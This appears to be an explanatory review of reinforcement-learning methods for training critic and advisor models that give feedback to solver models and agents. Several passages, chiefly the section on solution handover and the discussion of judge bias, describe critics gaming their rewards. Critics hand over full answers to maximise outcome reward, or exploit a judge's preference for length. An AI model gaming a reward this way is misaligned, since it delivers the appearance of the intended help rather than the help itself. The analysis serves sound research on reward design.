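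Learning to judge may also improve a critic's advice. In another test, Xi and colleagues used an external check to identify the wrong attempts, so the critics' verdicts no longer mattered. Their critic still outperformed the others. Repeating both stages raised the solver's accuracy on MATH from 48.6% to 51.0%.

### RefCritic: a joint reward

Accurate verdicts don't guarantee useful advice, though. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned critics on about 10,000 critiques from a larger model, keeping only those with accurate verdicts. With Qwen2.5-14B as the base model, verdict accuracy on AIME25, a set of 30 hard competition problems, rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the solver's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. They found that the critics often reached correct verdicts through poor reasoning and gave vague suggestions. The 80.6% may also overstate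 how well the critics judged solutions. The solver was wrong about 86% of the time, so unless the test used a balanced sample of attempts, a critic that always answered "incorrect" would have scored higher.

Their reinforcement learning reward has two terms:

**R = (1 if the verdict is accurate) + λ × (share of revisions that are right)**

The second term counts only if the attempt was wrong and the critic judged it wrong. A critic reviewing correct work can earn at most 1, for approving it, which removes the easy revision reward. In this system, the solver revises only the attempts that the critic rejects.

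This reward somewhat favours rejection. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right and s the probability that the critic's advice would repair it if it were wrong. The expected reward is p for approving the attempt and (1 − p)(1 + λs) for rejecting it. If λ is 1 and s is 0.5, rejection has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.6, so the critic has an incentive to reject some attempts that are more likely right than wrong. This can still improve accuracy, since at p = 0.6 revising an attempt helps on average as long as the solver spoils fewer than a third of its right answers. But the reward doesn't measure that damage, because it ignores revisions of right answers.

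For each critique, Tang and colleagues averaged results across eight revisions. With eight critiques per attempt, this can take 64 revisions. To save computation, they set λ to 0 for the first 600 training steps and to 1 for the next 300, so RefCritic also trains verdicts first. They included at most one right and one wrong attempt per problem in the training data so that a critic couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

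The results for Qwen2.5-14B, including a control that continued with the verdict reward alone, were:

| Critic's training | AIME25 (%) | AIME24 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdict reward, then more of the same | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |
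| Both rewards from the start | 19.5 | 21.4 | 54.3 |

The revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points over the control. Most of the improvement over having no critic came from the verdict reward, which is surprising for a method designed around revision. One likely reason is that the critic learned to check solutions more thoroughly, since its average output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens during reinforcement learning.

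With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a stronger model trained for long reasoning, the revision reward made even less difference. Accuracy on AIME25 rose from 49.1% without a critic to 55.1% after verdict training and 56.3% after adding the revision reward, but accuracy on the other two benchmarks was slightly lower with the revision reward. Tang and colleagues didn't run the control for this model.

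### RCO: rewards without a checkable answer

These rewards all need a program that can check whether an answer is correct. For summaries and plans, RL4F used similarity to a reference text. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), which instead uses a judge model to assess whether each revision is better than the original.

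For each original response, the critic writes N critiques, and the solver writes M revisions in response to each one. The judge gives a revision 1 point if it prefers it to the original, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The average over its M revisions is the critique's utility:

**U(c) = (1/M) × Σ(j) score of revision j against the original**

If the judge prefers three of five revisions to the original response, rates one equal and rates one worse, the critique's utility is 3.5/5 = 0.7. Yu and colleagues used four critiques per response and five revisions per critique. They ran every comparison in both orders, because judge models can favour a response for its position. That makes 40 judgements per response, or 320,000 for the 8,000 responses in their training set.

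Judging revisions may also be more reliable than judging critiques. In Yu and colleagues' human evaluation, pairs of raters agreed on the better revision in 73.5% to 79.5% of cases, but on the better critique in only 58.5% to 63%.

Unlike CTRL, RCO collects all its critiques before training starts. The method then adjusts the critic so that each critique's probability changes by a factor that depends on its utility:

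**new probability / old probability = exp(U(c)/β) / Z**

where Z is the average of exp(U/β) over the critiques of the same response, and a squared-error loss on the logarithm of this ratio moves the critic towards the target. With Yu and colleagues' β of 0.1, suppose four critiques have utilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The exponentials are about 8,103, 1,097, 148 and 20, so Z is about 2,342. The targets are to make the best critique 3.5 times as probable, the second about half as probable, the third a sixteenth and the last less than a hundredth. If all four have equal utilities, every ratio is 1 and the critic learns nothing from them, just as in a GRPO group with equal rewards.

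Yu and colleagues trained five critics on dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. In the tests, GPT-4 compared the revisions with the originals. With LLaMA-3-8B as the critic, training raised average utility from 75.8% to 84.3%. The baseline is high because almost any second attempt tends to win, and even solvers revising without a critique scored 72.6%. Utility also doesn't measure how large an improvement is. A critique earns the full score whether it fixes one awkward phrase or a serious factual error in all five revisions.

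Critique-RL has a variant for open-ended tasks whose reward reflects the size of an improvement. A reward model scores news summaries before and after revision, and the critic is rewarded for a high score on the revision and for accurately predicting the original's score. The average summary score was 19.69 without a critic, 19.94 with an untrained critic and 20.81 with the trained critic. However, the same reward model provided both the training rewards and the test scores, so the gain may partly reflect that model's particular preferences.

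### What the judge's errors do

Suppose a judge picks the better response with probability q, and its errors are random. If a share u of a critique's revisions are truly better than the original, the measured utility will on average be

**(1 − q) + (2q − 1) × u**

Random judging errors therefore keep critiques in the right order on average but shrink the differences between them. If one critique improves the response 80% of the time and another 40%, a judge that is right 86% of the time would measure an average difference of 29 percentage points instead of 40. A judge that is right 54% of the time would measure only 3 points. An average over five revisions typically varies by about 20 points by chance, so the less accurate judge would often rank the two critiques wrongly.

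Yu and colleagues tested this by training LLaMA-3-8B with six different judges. RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, gives a rough measure of each judge's accuracy:

| Judge used in training | Accuracy on RewardBench (%) | Utility after training, judged by GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.1 | 84.3 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 90.1 | 83.6 |
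| The critic's own base model | 69.7 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Critic | 89.3 | 81.5 |
| PairRM | 54.2 | 77.5 |

(The figure for Skywork-Critic is the average of its five task scores. Yu and colleagues print 83.9, which doesn't match them.)

PairRM, whose accuracy was close to chance, gave by far the smallest improvement over the untrained critic's 75.8%. Among the other five judges, higher accuracy didn't lead to a better critic, and even the critic's own base model worked almost as well as much larger judges. So RCO seems to tolerate a lot of random error.

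Systematic errors in the judge are more dangerous than random ones because averaging over more revisions won't remove them. If a judge prefers longer answers, for example, a critic can earn reward by always asking for more detail. Scoring the results with GPT-4 may not reveal such a bias if GPT-4 shares it. The best evidence that the critic improves more than style comes from tasks with checkable answers. Revisions guided by the trained LLaMA-3-8B critic were right on 70.97% of GSM8K problems, compared with 58.11% for the untrained critic and 42.05% for the original responses. Dialogues and summaries, the tasks that most need a preference judge, have no such check.

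### The four transitions compared

*ProCrit* rewards feedback for sarcasm detection with +1 if the solver's answer goes from wrong to right, −1 if it goes from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. Giving no reward for feedback without an observable improvement is meant to keep the critic from learning to make generic or unnecessary comments. With only two possible labels, this is the same as Xi and colleagues' reward for change in correctness.

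The table shows the reward each design gives for the four possible transitions. Where a cell has two values, the higher one requires an accurate verdict. The RCO row assumes a judge that scores only correctness, and the RefCritic row assumes λ = 1 and one revision.

| Reward | Right → right | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Wrong → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final correctness (CTRL) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
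| Change in correctness (ProCrit's outcome term) | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Weighted correction | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Critique-RL, first stage | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |
| Critique-RL, second stage, β = 0.2 | 1.2 or 1 | 0.2 or 0 | 1.2 or 1 | 0.2 or 0 |
| RefCritic | 1 or 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 or 0 |
| RCO | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ReCrit (trains the solver) | +0.6 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 |

Some of these differences disappear in training. If one critique in a group of eight leads the solver to change a right answer to a wrong one, rewarding final correctness gives seven 1s and a 0, while rewarding change in correctness gives seven 0s and a −1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so both rewards give the same advantages. ProCrit uses GRPO on critiques of a shared draft, so its reward trains the critic exactly as a reward for final correctness would. The 0.2 in weighted correction would also have no effect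 under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales it. It could matter for Xi and colleagues, whose algorithm, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other critiques but doesn't rescale.

When Xi and colleagues replaced final correctness with change in correctness as the second-stage reward, solver accuracy fell from 48.6% to 48.2% on MATH and from 56.7% to 53.9% on AQuA. If each group shared a first attempt, the two rewards were equivalent and these gaps are noise. AQuA has only 254 test questions, so 2.8 points is seven questions. Most of the differences in solver accuracy between their AQuA ablations are no larger than that, but the drop in verdict accuracy from 68.2% to 61.6% is more than twice as large.

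Critic designs differ mainly in the verdict term. Two critiques of the same attempt can reach different verdicts, so this term can reward them differently. In *ProCrit*, it gives the critic +1 for scoring a right draft high or a wrong draft low, −1 for the reverse, and 0 for a middle score. Removing it lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 83.1 to 82.2 on the sarcasm detection benchmark MMSD2.0. Removing the outcome term lowered F1 to 82.6, and removing a reward for correct formatting lowered it to 82.4, so none of these effects is large. Sarcasm detection is also a weak test of the value of advice, because with two labels an accurate verdict already reveals the answer.

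### ReCrit: training the model that receives the challenge

Xu and colleagues use the four transitions to train the solver rather than a critic. Their method, ReCrit, trains the solver to decide whether to change its answer when it receives a stock remark. Because the solver writes several first answers to each question, a group can contain both right and wrong ones. The rewards for different transitions are then compared with one another, so their relative sizes matter.

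Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1 increased the correction rate from 3.48% to 5.09%. Raising it to 0.4 led to fewer corrections and more right answers changed to wrong ones, presumably because the larger penalty gave the solver more incentive to change any answer it had low confidence in.

With Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over three science benchmarks, rewarding only the final answer barely changed the net gain from the second turn, which went from 0.11 points before training to 0.17. Rewarding transitions between the first and second answers raised the gain to 4.21 points, and adjusting the weights and the emphasis on the second answer raised it to 6.43. The full system reached 8.97, but it includes another trained model that reads the candidate answers and chooses the final one. That model raised the correction rate from 8.11% to 13.54% and the regression rate from 1.68% to 4.58%,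 so its effect goes beyond formatting.

Giving a reward of 1 for a repaired answer and only 0.6 for one that was right throughout could in principle encourage a solver to start with a wrong answer. ReCrit limits this risk by training mainly on the second answer. The solvers' first answers show no clear sign of the problem. First-answer accuracy fell slightly on all three benchmarks for the 4B model, but for the 9B model it rose on two and stayed the same on the third.

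### Which reward suits which task

For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, the evidence favours rewarding the critic for both its verdict and the solver's revision. Training on verdicts first makes sense because it takes little compute, and the verdict term should stay afterwards. RefCritic's version of the reward suits systems in which the solver revises only rejected work. If the solver revises after every critique, Critique-RL's version is safer because its reward also falls when the solver changes a right answer to a wrong one.

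The verdict term matters less if something else, such as a test suite for code, will identify failures when the critic is in use. Developers can then train the critic only on failed attempts and reward successful repairs, which also keeps it from being rewarded for approving work that was already right.

RCO suits dialogue, summaries and other tasks where people can compare two answers but no program can check whether an answer is correct. Developers should check the judge for systematic biases, such as a preference for longer answers, before working further on its overall accuracy. ReCrit suits assistants whose users may object without good reason. A better critic would not help there because the feedback comes from the user.

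## How are critics trained for agents that act over many steps?

In most of the systems above, the solver writes an answer, reads a critique and revises the answer. An agent instead takes an action, such as a web search or a shell command, reads the result and chooses the next action, often repeating this dozens of times before the task ends.

Critics are harder to train for agents that act over many steps. The task usually yields a single reward at the end, which depends on every action and every piece of advice along the way. The critic can give advice at any step, and the same advice may help at one step and distract at the next. To compare two critiques fairly, developers also have to run the agent from the same situation once with each critique, which means restoring the files, orders or household objects between runs.

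### Advice after a failed attempt

Critics can wait until an attempt is over, which avoids having to choose a moment to give feedback. In *Retroformer*, Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023) trained a critic that reads the record of a failed attempt and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The frozen solver, GPT-3, then starts the task again with the reflection in its prompt, so developers only have to reset the environment to its starting point.

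If G(i) is the final score of attempt i, the reflection's reward is

**reward = G(i + 1) − G(i)**

One of the test sets was HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Answers are scored by F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the given answer and those of the right one. One question was which Teen Titans spin-off series a certain actress had a role in. GPT-3 answered "Teen Titans and Teen Titans Go!", but the right answer was "Teen Titans Go!". GPT-3's answer contains all three correct words and two extra ones ("and" doesn't count), so precision is 3/5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.75. The reward for a reflection is the gain in F1, so one that corrects this answer gets a reward of 0.25, while one that leads to this answer from one that scored 0 gets 0.75.

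This oddity did little harm, because Yao and colleagues mainly used the scores to compare reflections. They sampled two reflections on the same failed attempt, ran a new attempt with each, and labelled the higher-scoring reflection as better. Subtracting the same G(i) from both scores doesn't change which is higher. They also set GPT-3's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its responses, so that differences in score would come mainly from the reflections.

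On 3,000 HotPotQA training questions, this produced 3,383 rated reflections, about a third of which had improved the score. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter critic on the successful ones. They then trained a reward model to predict which of two reflections would work better, and trained the critic further with PPO, using those predictions as the reward. This last stage saves compute because the solver doesn't have to run, but the critic learns from predicted outcomes rather than actual ones. The reward model also had little data to learn from, especially in the other two test environments. ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, supplied 523 reflections, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, only 267.

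The table compares the trained critic with Reflexion, an earlier method in which an untrained model writes the reflections:

| Source of reflections | Retries | HotPotQA (%) | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34 | 62.7 | 33 |
| Reflexion | 1 | 42 | 76.9 | 35 |
| Retroformer | 1 | 48 | 97.8 | 34 |
| Reflexion | 4 | 50 | 84.3 | 35 |
| Retroformer | 4 | 54 | 100 | 36 |

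The gain on ALFWorld is large, with 28 more of the 134 games solved after one retry. HotPotQA and WebShop had 100 test tasks each, so the differences after four retries amount to four tasks on HotPotQA and one on WebShop, which could be chance. Yao and colleagues attribute the weak WebShop result to how much exploration shopping requires.

Some of the gain may also come from selection, because Yao and colleagues sampled several reflections when using the critic and used the reward model to pick the best one. The setting also makes the critic's job easier. The solver tries again only after the environment has reported a failure, so the critic doesn't have to judge whether an attempt succeeded and can't turn a successful attempt into a failed one. Outside a simulator, there may be no such report, and an agent that has cancelled the wrong customer's order can't fix the mistake by starting again.

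### Advice before an attempt and at intervals

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, used GRPO to train small models to advise commercial ones, with the solver's task reward as the training signal. In their simplest arrangement, the advisor reads the task and writes its advice before the solver begins. They tested this on translating Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, into English. On chrF, which measures how closely a translation resembles a reference text, GPT-4o mini scored 33.1 alone, 33.2 with an untrained advisor and 45.8 with a trained one. A human expert scored 51.6.

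Advice written before the solver starts can't respond to its mistakes, so the advisor must have learned something the solver doesn't know. In one test, the solver had to write reviews for named people, each with a preferred length that only the reward revealed. For someone who wanted ten words, the untrained advisor made up a preference for detail and recommended 500 to 600 words, while the trained advisor recommended 8 to 10. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, training the advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to the advisor having nothing useful to learn.

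On a harder task, the advisor read the solver's first attempt, as in CTRL. The solver, GPT-4.1 mini, had to calculate a person's tax bill or refund from a tax profile and the filing instructions. It got 64.8% of cases right alone, 52.0% after revising with an untrained advisor, and 76.8% after revising with a trained one. The test set had only 25 cases, so the trained advisor's gain over no advisor amounts to three cases. Its gain over the untrained advisor is about twice as large.

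Neither translation nor tax calculation requires a long series of actions. Asawa and colleagues' test with many steps involved fixing bugs in Tenacity, a Python library, where the advisor gave new advice after every five actions. They wanted the agent to work faster without solving fewer problems, and so used the reward

**R = 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) / 40 if the agent fixes the bug, otherwise 0**

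A fix in 20 steps earns 0.75 and a fix in 10 steps earns 0.875. Speed therefore matters much less than success. They also removed training problems that the unadvised solver, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had failed in all five trial runs, which left 56 of 100. The results on 49 test problems were:

| Advisor | Bugs fixed (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 19.1 |
| Untrained | 52.6 | 13.7 |
| Trained | 61.2 | 14.4 |

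The untrained advisor already made the agent faster, but the agent made fewer successful fixes. If successful runs took the average number of steps, the expected reward would be about 0.47 without an advisor, 0.44 with the untrained one and 0.50 with the trained one. So training mostly restored the lost fixes while keeping the speed. In one published example, the untrained advisor wrote a four-part plan with sample code for a possible fix, while the trained one gave a single command to search the code for "statistics", the name of the faulty property.

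### One reward for many pieces of advice

A coding run of 14 steps includes about three pieces of advice from the critic, and GRPO gives them all the same advantage. If the first is excellent but the third ruins the run, training makes both less likely.

*AdviSD* illustrates the problem with an agent that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identifier when booking. An advisor can give advice or stay silent before each of the agent's responses. When a booking fails, the reward doesn't show that the advisor should have recommended looking up the identifier, or that its advice on the flight search made no difference.

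The method therefore adds a second training signal. After an imperfect run, another model reads the record, marks up to five decisions where different advice might have helped, and suggests a correction for each. The advisor then calculates the probability of the solver's recorded response with and without the original advice. If the two values are close, the method discards the correction, because advice at that point probably had little effect. It keeps marked decisions where the advisor gave no advice, since there is none to test. Finally, a copy of the advisor sees the corrections, and the advisor learns to match the copy's word choices without seeing the corrections itself.

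On BFCL-v3, a test of multi-step tool use, the average scores were:

| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Untrained | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Outcome reward, all corrections | 62.7 | 59.7 |
| Outcome reward, random corrections | 62.9 | 60.6 |
| Outcome reward, selected corrections | 67.8 | 63.1 |

The outcome reward helps by itself, and adding the selected corrections at least doubles the gain. Adding every correction instead improves the result by only about one point, so most of the extra gain depends on choosing the right ones. This is somewhat surprising, because the selection relies on the advisor's own predictions of the solver's response, and an 8-billion-parameter advisor predicts Gemini's or Claude's responses imperfectly. The corrections also come from a model that interprets the failure,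 so this advisor no longer learns from outcomes alone.

### Advice in the middle of an attempt

Polezhaev and colleagues took another approach to the credit problem with Caddie, which tests one critique at a time. A training step works like this:

1. The frozen agent starts a task and stops at a randomly chosen step k, between 1 and 10 for questions and between 2 and 10 for household chores.
2. The critic reads everything that has happened and writes G different critiques, each with an analysis of the run and advice for the next steps.
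3. A program adds each critique to a separate copy of the agent's history. The agent then continues from step k to the end of the task, N times for each critique.
4. Each critique earns the average final reward of its N continuations.
5. DAPO updates the critic from these rewards.

In symbols, the reward of critique i is

**R(i) = (1/N) × Σ(n) final reward of continuation n after critique i**

The critiques all follow the same history, so any difference in reward comes from the critique or from chance in the continuation. In Asawa and colleagues' coding test, by contrast, the runs in a group begin to differ after the first piece of advice, so later advice responds to different situations. A critique in the wrong format immediately gets a reward of −1, so the agent does not have to be run.

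Branching requires an environment that developers can restore to an earlier state. If an agent searches a fixed collection of texts, they can replay its earlier steps. A coding agent may have edited files and started programs, so developers would have to save and restore both. If the agent has sent messages to an outside service, restoration may be impossible.

Polezhaev and colleagues trained critics with 4 billion parameters for a solver of the same size, Qwen3-4B. One task was MuSiQue, whose questions require the agent to link two to four facts. The agent searched either 20 passages supplied with the question or the whole of Wikipedia. They chose such tasks partly because the agent still has to gather information after the critique, whereas on self-contained mathematics problems their critics learned to write out the solution. For ALFWorld, they trained on three of the six types of chore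 and tested on all six. The success rates over eight runs per task were:

| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages (%) | MuSiQue, Wikipedia (%) | ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.56 | 10.38 | 23.79 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.25 | 16.06 | 20.24 |
| Untrained Kimi K3 | 29.13 | 19.19 | 30.22 |
| Caddie | 46.88 | 21.13 | 49.72 |

Comparing the second and fourth rows gives the best estimate of what training added, because both critics started as the same model and the agent consulted them in the same way. Training added 24 points with supplied passages, five with Wikipedia, and 29 on ALFWorld, where the untrained critic had lowered the success rate. With Wikipedia, the trained critic is only two points ahead of Kimi K3, a much larger model, and the standard errors are a little over two points, so the trained critic may not be better.

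The method needs a lot of computation. The MuSiQue critics trained for 2,000 steps with a batch size of 128, which implies at least about 250,000 critiques, nearly all followed by a continuation. Retroformer's critic for HotPotQA learned from 3,383 rated reflections. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes a compromise that needs less computation. An advisor learns by imitating a teacher model's advice, and developers measure the solver's improvement only to decide which saved version of the advisor to keep.

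### Four ways to score a continuation

If critique i leads to success with probability q, a single continuation gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the variance of the average over N independent continuations is

**variance of R(i) = q × (1 − q) / N**

With q = 0.5 and one continuation, the variance is 0.25, so the reward typically differs from the true value by 0.5. Five continuations reduce the variance to 0.05 and the typical error to 0.22. For q = 0.9, the typical error is smaller, falling from 0.30 to 0.13, so critiques with uncertain effects are the hardest to score.

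Polezhaev and colleagues found little difference between critics trained with N = 1 and N = 5. Success rates on a small set of validation questions followed similar curves, though they fluctuated less for N = 5 after about 1,000 steps, and the final results on the full validation set were also similar. Testing 16 critiques in one situation takes 80 continuations with N = 5. With N = 1, the same 80 continuations could test 16 critiques in each of five situations, and this greater variety probably makes up for the noisier scores. Asawa and colleagues also considered averaging over several solver responses but decided that it would take too much compute.

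Polezhaev and colleagues also tried comparing each critique with no critique at all. They ran the agent M times from step k without advice, took the average reward as a baseline and gave each critique the advantage

**A(i) = R(i) − average reward without a critique**

Suppose the agent succeeds 30% of the time without advice, and four critiques earn 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The usual method compares each critique with their average, 0.55, so it discourages the first two. With the new baseline of 0.3, all four get a positive advantage. In theory, this baseline doesn't change the average direction of an unclipped update, because it doesn't depend on which critique the critic wrote, but clipping and a limited number of samples can make it matter in practice. Polezhaev and colleagues suggest that it may help early in training, when many critiques do harm, and hinder later, when nearly all critiques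 help but some help much more than others.

The last variant is a counterfactual reward. It pairs each continuation with one that has no critique and uses the same random numbers for both:

**R(i) = final reward with the critique − final reward without it**

The result is +1, −1 or 0, as in the reward for change in correctness. Sharing the random numbers is meant to cancel out luck, but this works only if the two runs remain similar. The method matches the random numbers by position in the generated text, so once the runs diverge, the same number may affect a search query in one and a final answer in the other. If the runs are independent and each succeeds half the time, the variance of the difference is 0.5, twice that of a single run. The difference would be less noisy than the plain reward only if the correlation between the runs exceeded one half, and Polezhaev and colleagues didn't measure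 that correlation.

The curves published by Polezhaev and colleagues don't clearly show which of the four variants is best. The curve for the counterfactual reward rises earliest, while the variant with the no-critique baseline starts well and then falls behind. But the curves come from only 20 questions, are smoothed, and have no error bars. With one run per question, a critic with a true success rate of 45% would score between about 34% and 56% in most evaluations. The team used the plain reward with N = 1 for its main results because it needed the least compute.

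### When should the advice arrive?

Timing can matter as much as training. Polezhaev and colleagues took two critics trained on MuSiQue with supplied passages and had each give one critique at a fixed step:

| Continuations per critique in training | Step 2 (%) | Step 3 (%) | Step 4 (%) | Step 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.12 | 17.75 | 30.88 | 33.69 |
| 5 | 23.06 | 13.81 | 27.88 | 32.56 |

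Moving the same critic's advice from step 3 to step 4 raised the agent's success rate from 17.75% to 30.88%. With advice at step 3, both critics left the agent below the 21.56% it reached without a critic in the main test. The standard errors are between 1.4 and 2.4 points and the dip appears for both critics, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Uneven training doesn't explain the dip either, because training covered steps 1 to 10 equally. In an airline customer-service task, Polezhaev and colleagues could see why timing mattered. Advice at step 2 could stop the agent from pursuing the wrong database entry, but by step 3 the agent had often already committed to it. They found other differences hard to explain.

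In the main tests, the agent can call the critic as a tool up to three times per task. It gets general feedback on the run so far but can't ask a specific question. Letting the agent choose when to get advice doesn't always beat giving it at a well-chosen fixed step. In one comparison that allowed a single critique, advice at step 4 led to 28.00% success and advice on request to 26.88%, a difference within the margin of error. But with advice on request, developers don't have to find a good step for every task and solver.

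Asawa and colleagues had less success with this approach, because commercial models rarely called the advisor when given the choice. Prompting may explain part of the difference. In their ALFWorld prompt, Polezhaev and colleagues described reviews as "part of the normal workflow, not a last resort" and told the agent to request at least one.

Another option is to train the critic to choose when to give feedback. *AdviSD* partly does this by also training its advisor's decisions to stay silent. When the researchers removed the extra training signal for moments when the advisor had wrongly stayed silent, scores fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points. *Steer, Don't Solve* leaves the choice of step to future work. A critic that chooses when to give feedback would also have to account for the agent's ability to notice and fix its own errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) therefore treats timing as a repeated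 choice between intervening and waiting, which gives the agent a chance to recover but uses more steps.

Intervening at the wrong moment can make an agent much less successful. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail. The model scored 0.94 at separating failing from successful runs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whenever it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotPotQA, the version that undid actions lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%. Nearly all of the drop came from interventions at the first two steps, often when the agent was about to give a correct answer. For another agent, Qwen-3-8B, a rule that allowed interventions only after step 5 did about as well as the best setting of the trained predictor, but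 both did worse than no intervention.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether a critic will help, by running about 50 tasks with and without it. The critic helps if the agent's failure rate exceeds d / (r + d), where r is the share of failures that the critic repairs and d is the share of successes that it spoils. This is equivalent to Zhang's condition for useful revision. In a trial with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, r was 12% and d was 56%, so the interventions would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test one kind of warning raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The estimate of d is rough, because the agent succeeded at only about five of the 50 trial tasks per run.

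They also conclude that intervening during a run has little to offer. They estimate that undoing actions on HotPotQA would have added only 4 to 8 points, even with perfect predictions of failure. That limit applies to their simple interventions, which give the agent little information about what to do differently. Caddie's gains of about 25 points with supplied passages and on ALFWorld come from other agents and set-ups, but they suggest that specific advice from a critic trained on the results of its advice can help much more than a well-timed warning.

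## Why do some critics hand over the answer, and what prevents it?

The more specific a critique is, the closer the critic comes to doing the task itself. In a solution handover, the critic supplies the answer or the exact next action, and the solver copies it. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained critics on step-by-step mathematics, they found that after a few hundred training steps, the critiques increasingly contained solutions that the solver only had to follow. They give no figures for that trial, but they explain why an outcome reward encourages such critiques.

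### Why copying earns the highest reward

If a critique contains a correct solution and the solver always copies it, every revision succeeds and the critique gets an average reward of 1, the maximum. A critique that only gives advice leaves some of the work to the solver, which may make a mistake, so its average reward is usually lower.

Suppose a critic writes four critiques of the same attempt, and the solver revises five times after each one:

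| Critique | Successes out of 5 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct full solution | 5 | 1.0 | +1.39 |
| Better advice | 3 | 0.6 | +0.28 |
| Weaker advice | 2 | 0.4 | −0.28 |
| Wrong full solution | 0 | 0.0 | −1.39 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the correct solution gets five times the advantage of the better advice. In general, a critique with reward R has a lower advantage than a correct solution that the other model copies, and the difference is (1 − R) divided by the standard deviation.

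In this group, the two solutions average 0.5, and so do the two pieces of advice. The update therefore makes the right solution more probable and the wrong one less probable, as reinforcement learning does when it trains a solver, but it doesn't favour solutions over advice in general. Once the critic's solutions are right more than half the time, handing them over gets a higher average reward than giving advice. That would explain why the behaviour took a few hundred steps to appear.

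With only one revision per critique, every reward is 0 or 1, so advice that happens to work gets the same reward as a correct solution. Training still favors handing over the solution, because a correct solution gets a reward of 1 more often.

In the extreme case, the critic always writes a complete solution and the solver always copies it. The critic's objective is then

**J = average over situations and critiques of the reward for the solution that the critique contains**

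The solver's ability no longer affects the reward, so the critic trains as a solver itself.

The clearest measurements come from tutoring, where the critic talks with the solver over several turns. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to tutor a frozen Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems. After each conversation, they sampled several answers from the solver, with the conversation still in its context, and rewarded the tutor with the share that were right. Training on this reward alone raised the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution from 29.3% to 89.5%, according to a separate judge model. The improvement in the solver's success rate grew from 11.3 to 36.2 percentage points.

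### Do solvers copy what they receive?

The argument depends on a solver that copies, and coding agents often do. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Claude Opus 4.6 gave feedback to coding agents every five or ten steps under two different prompts. The detailed prompt asked for specific guidance. The high-level prompt forbade commands, code changes and even hints about where in the code to look. The researchers then counted how many lines of each submitted patch came directly from the critic, using a sample of 50 tasks:

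| Prompt | Steps between critiques | Average share of patch copied (%) | Patches with over 30% copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 5 | 32 | 23 of 50 |
| High-level | 5 | 1 | 1 of 50 |
| Detailed | 10 | 27 | 10 of 49 |
| High-level | 10 | 0 | 0 of 49 |

The agent solved 32 of the 50 tasks with detailed critiques and 22 with high-level ones. The same pattern held on the full benchmark of 500 tasks. Detailed critiques raised the number solved from 134 to 203 for Qwen3-32B and from 191 to 240 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

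*Steer, Don't Solve* attributes the advantage to copying rather than to better reasoning by the agent. One example that fits this explanation well is a task from Django, a web framework, in which Opus wrote out a faulty method and its replacement, and the agent copied the replacement into a patch that passed. But the paper does not report how many heavily copied patches passed. Detailed critiques also contain more diagnosis, which may have helped the agent in other ways.

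Copying can also go wrong when the critic is unsure. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, Opus suggested changing some existing classes or possibly adding a new one. The agent chose the new class, wrote 46 lines around it and failed. The reference solution doesn't contain that class.

Detailed critiques seemed to lose their advantage when the critic was much smaller. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter critics to imitate either the detailed or the high-level critiques. Qwen3-32B solved 13.8% of the 500 tasks with the high-level critic and 12.6% with the detailed one. Qwen3-Next-80B solved 25.2% and 24.6%, respectively. These differences, of six tasks and three tasks, are small enough to be chance.

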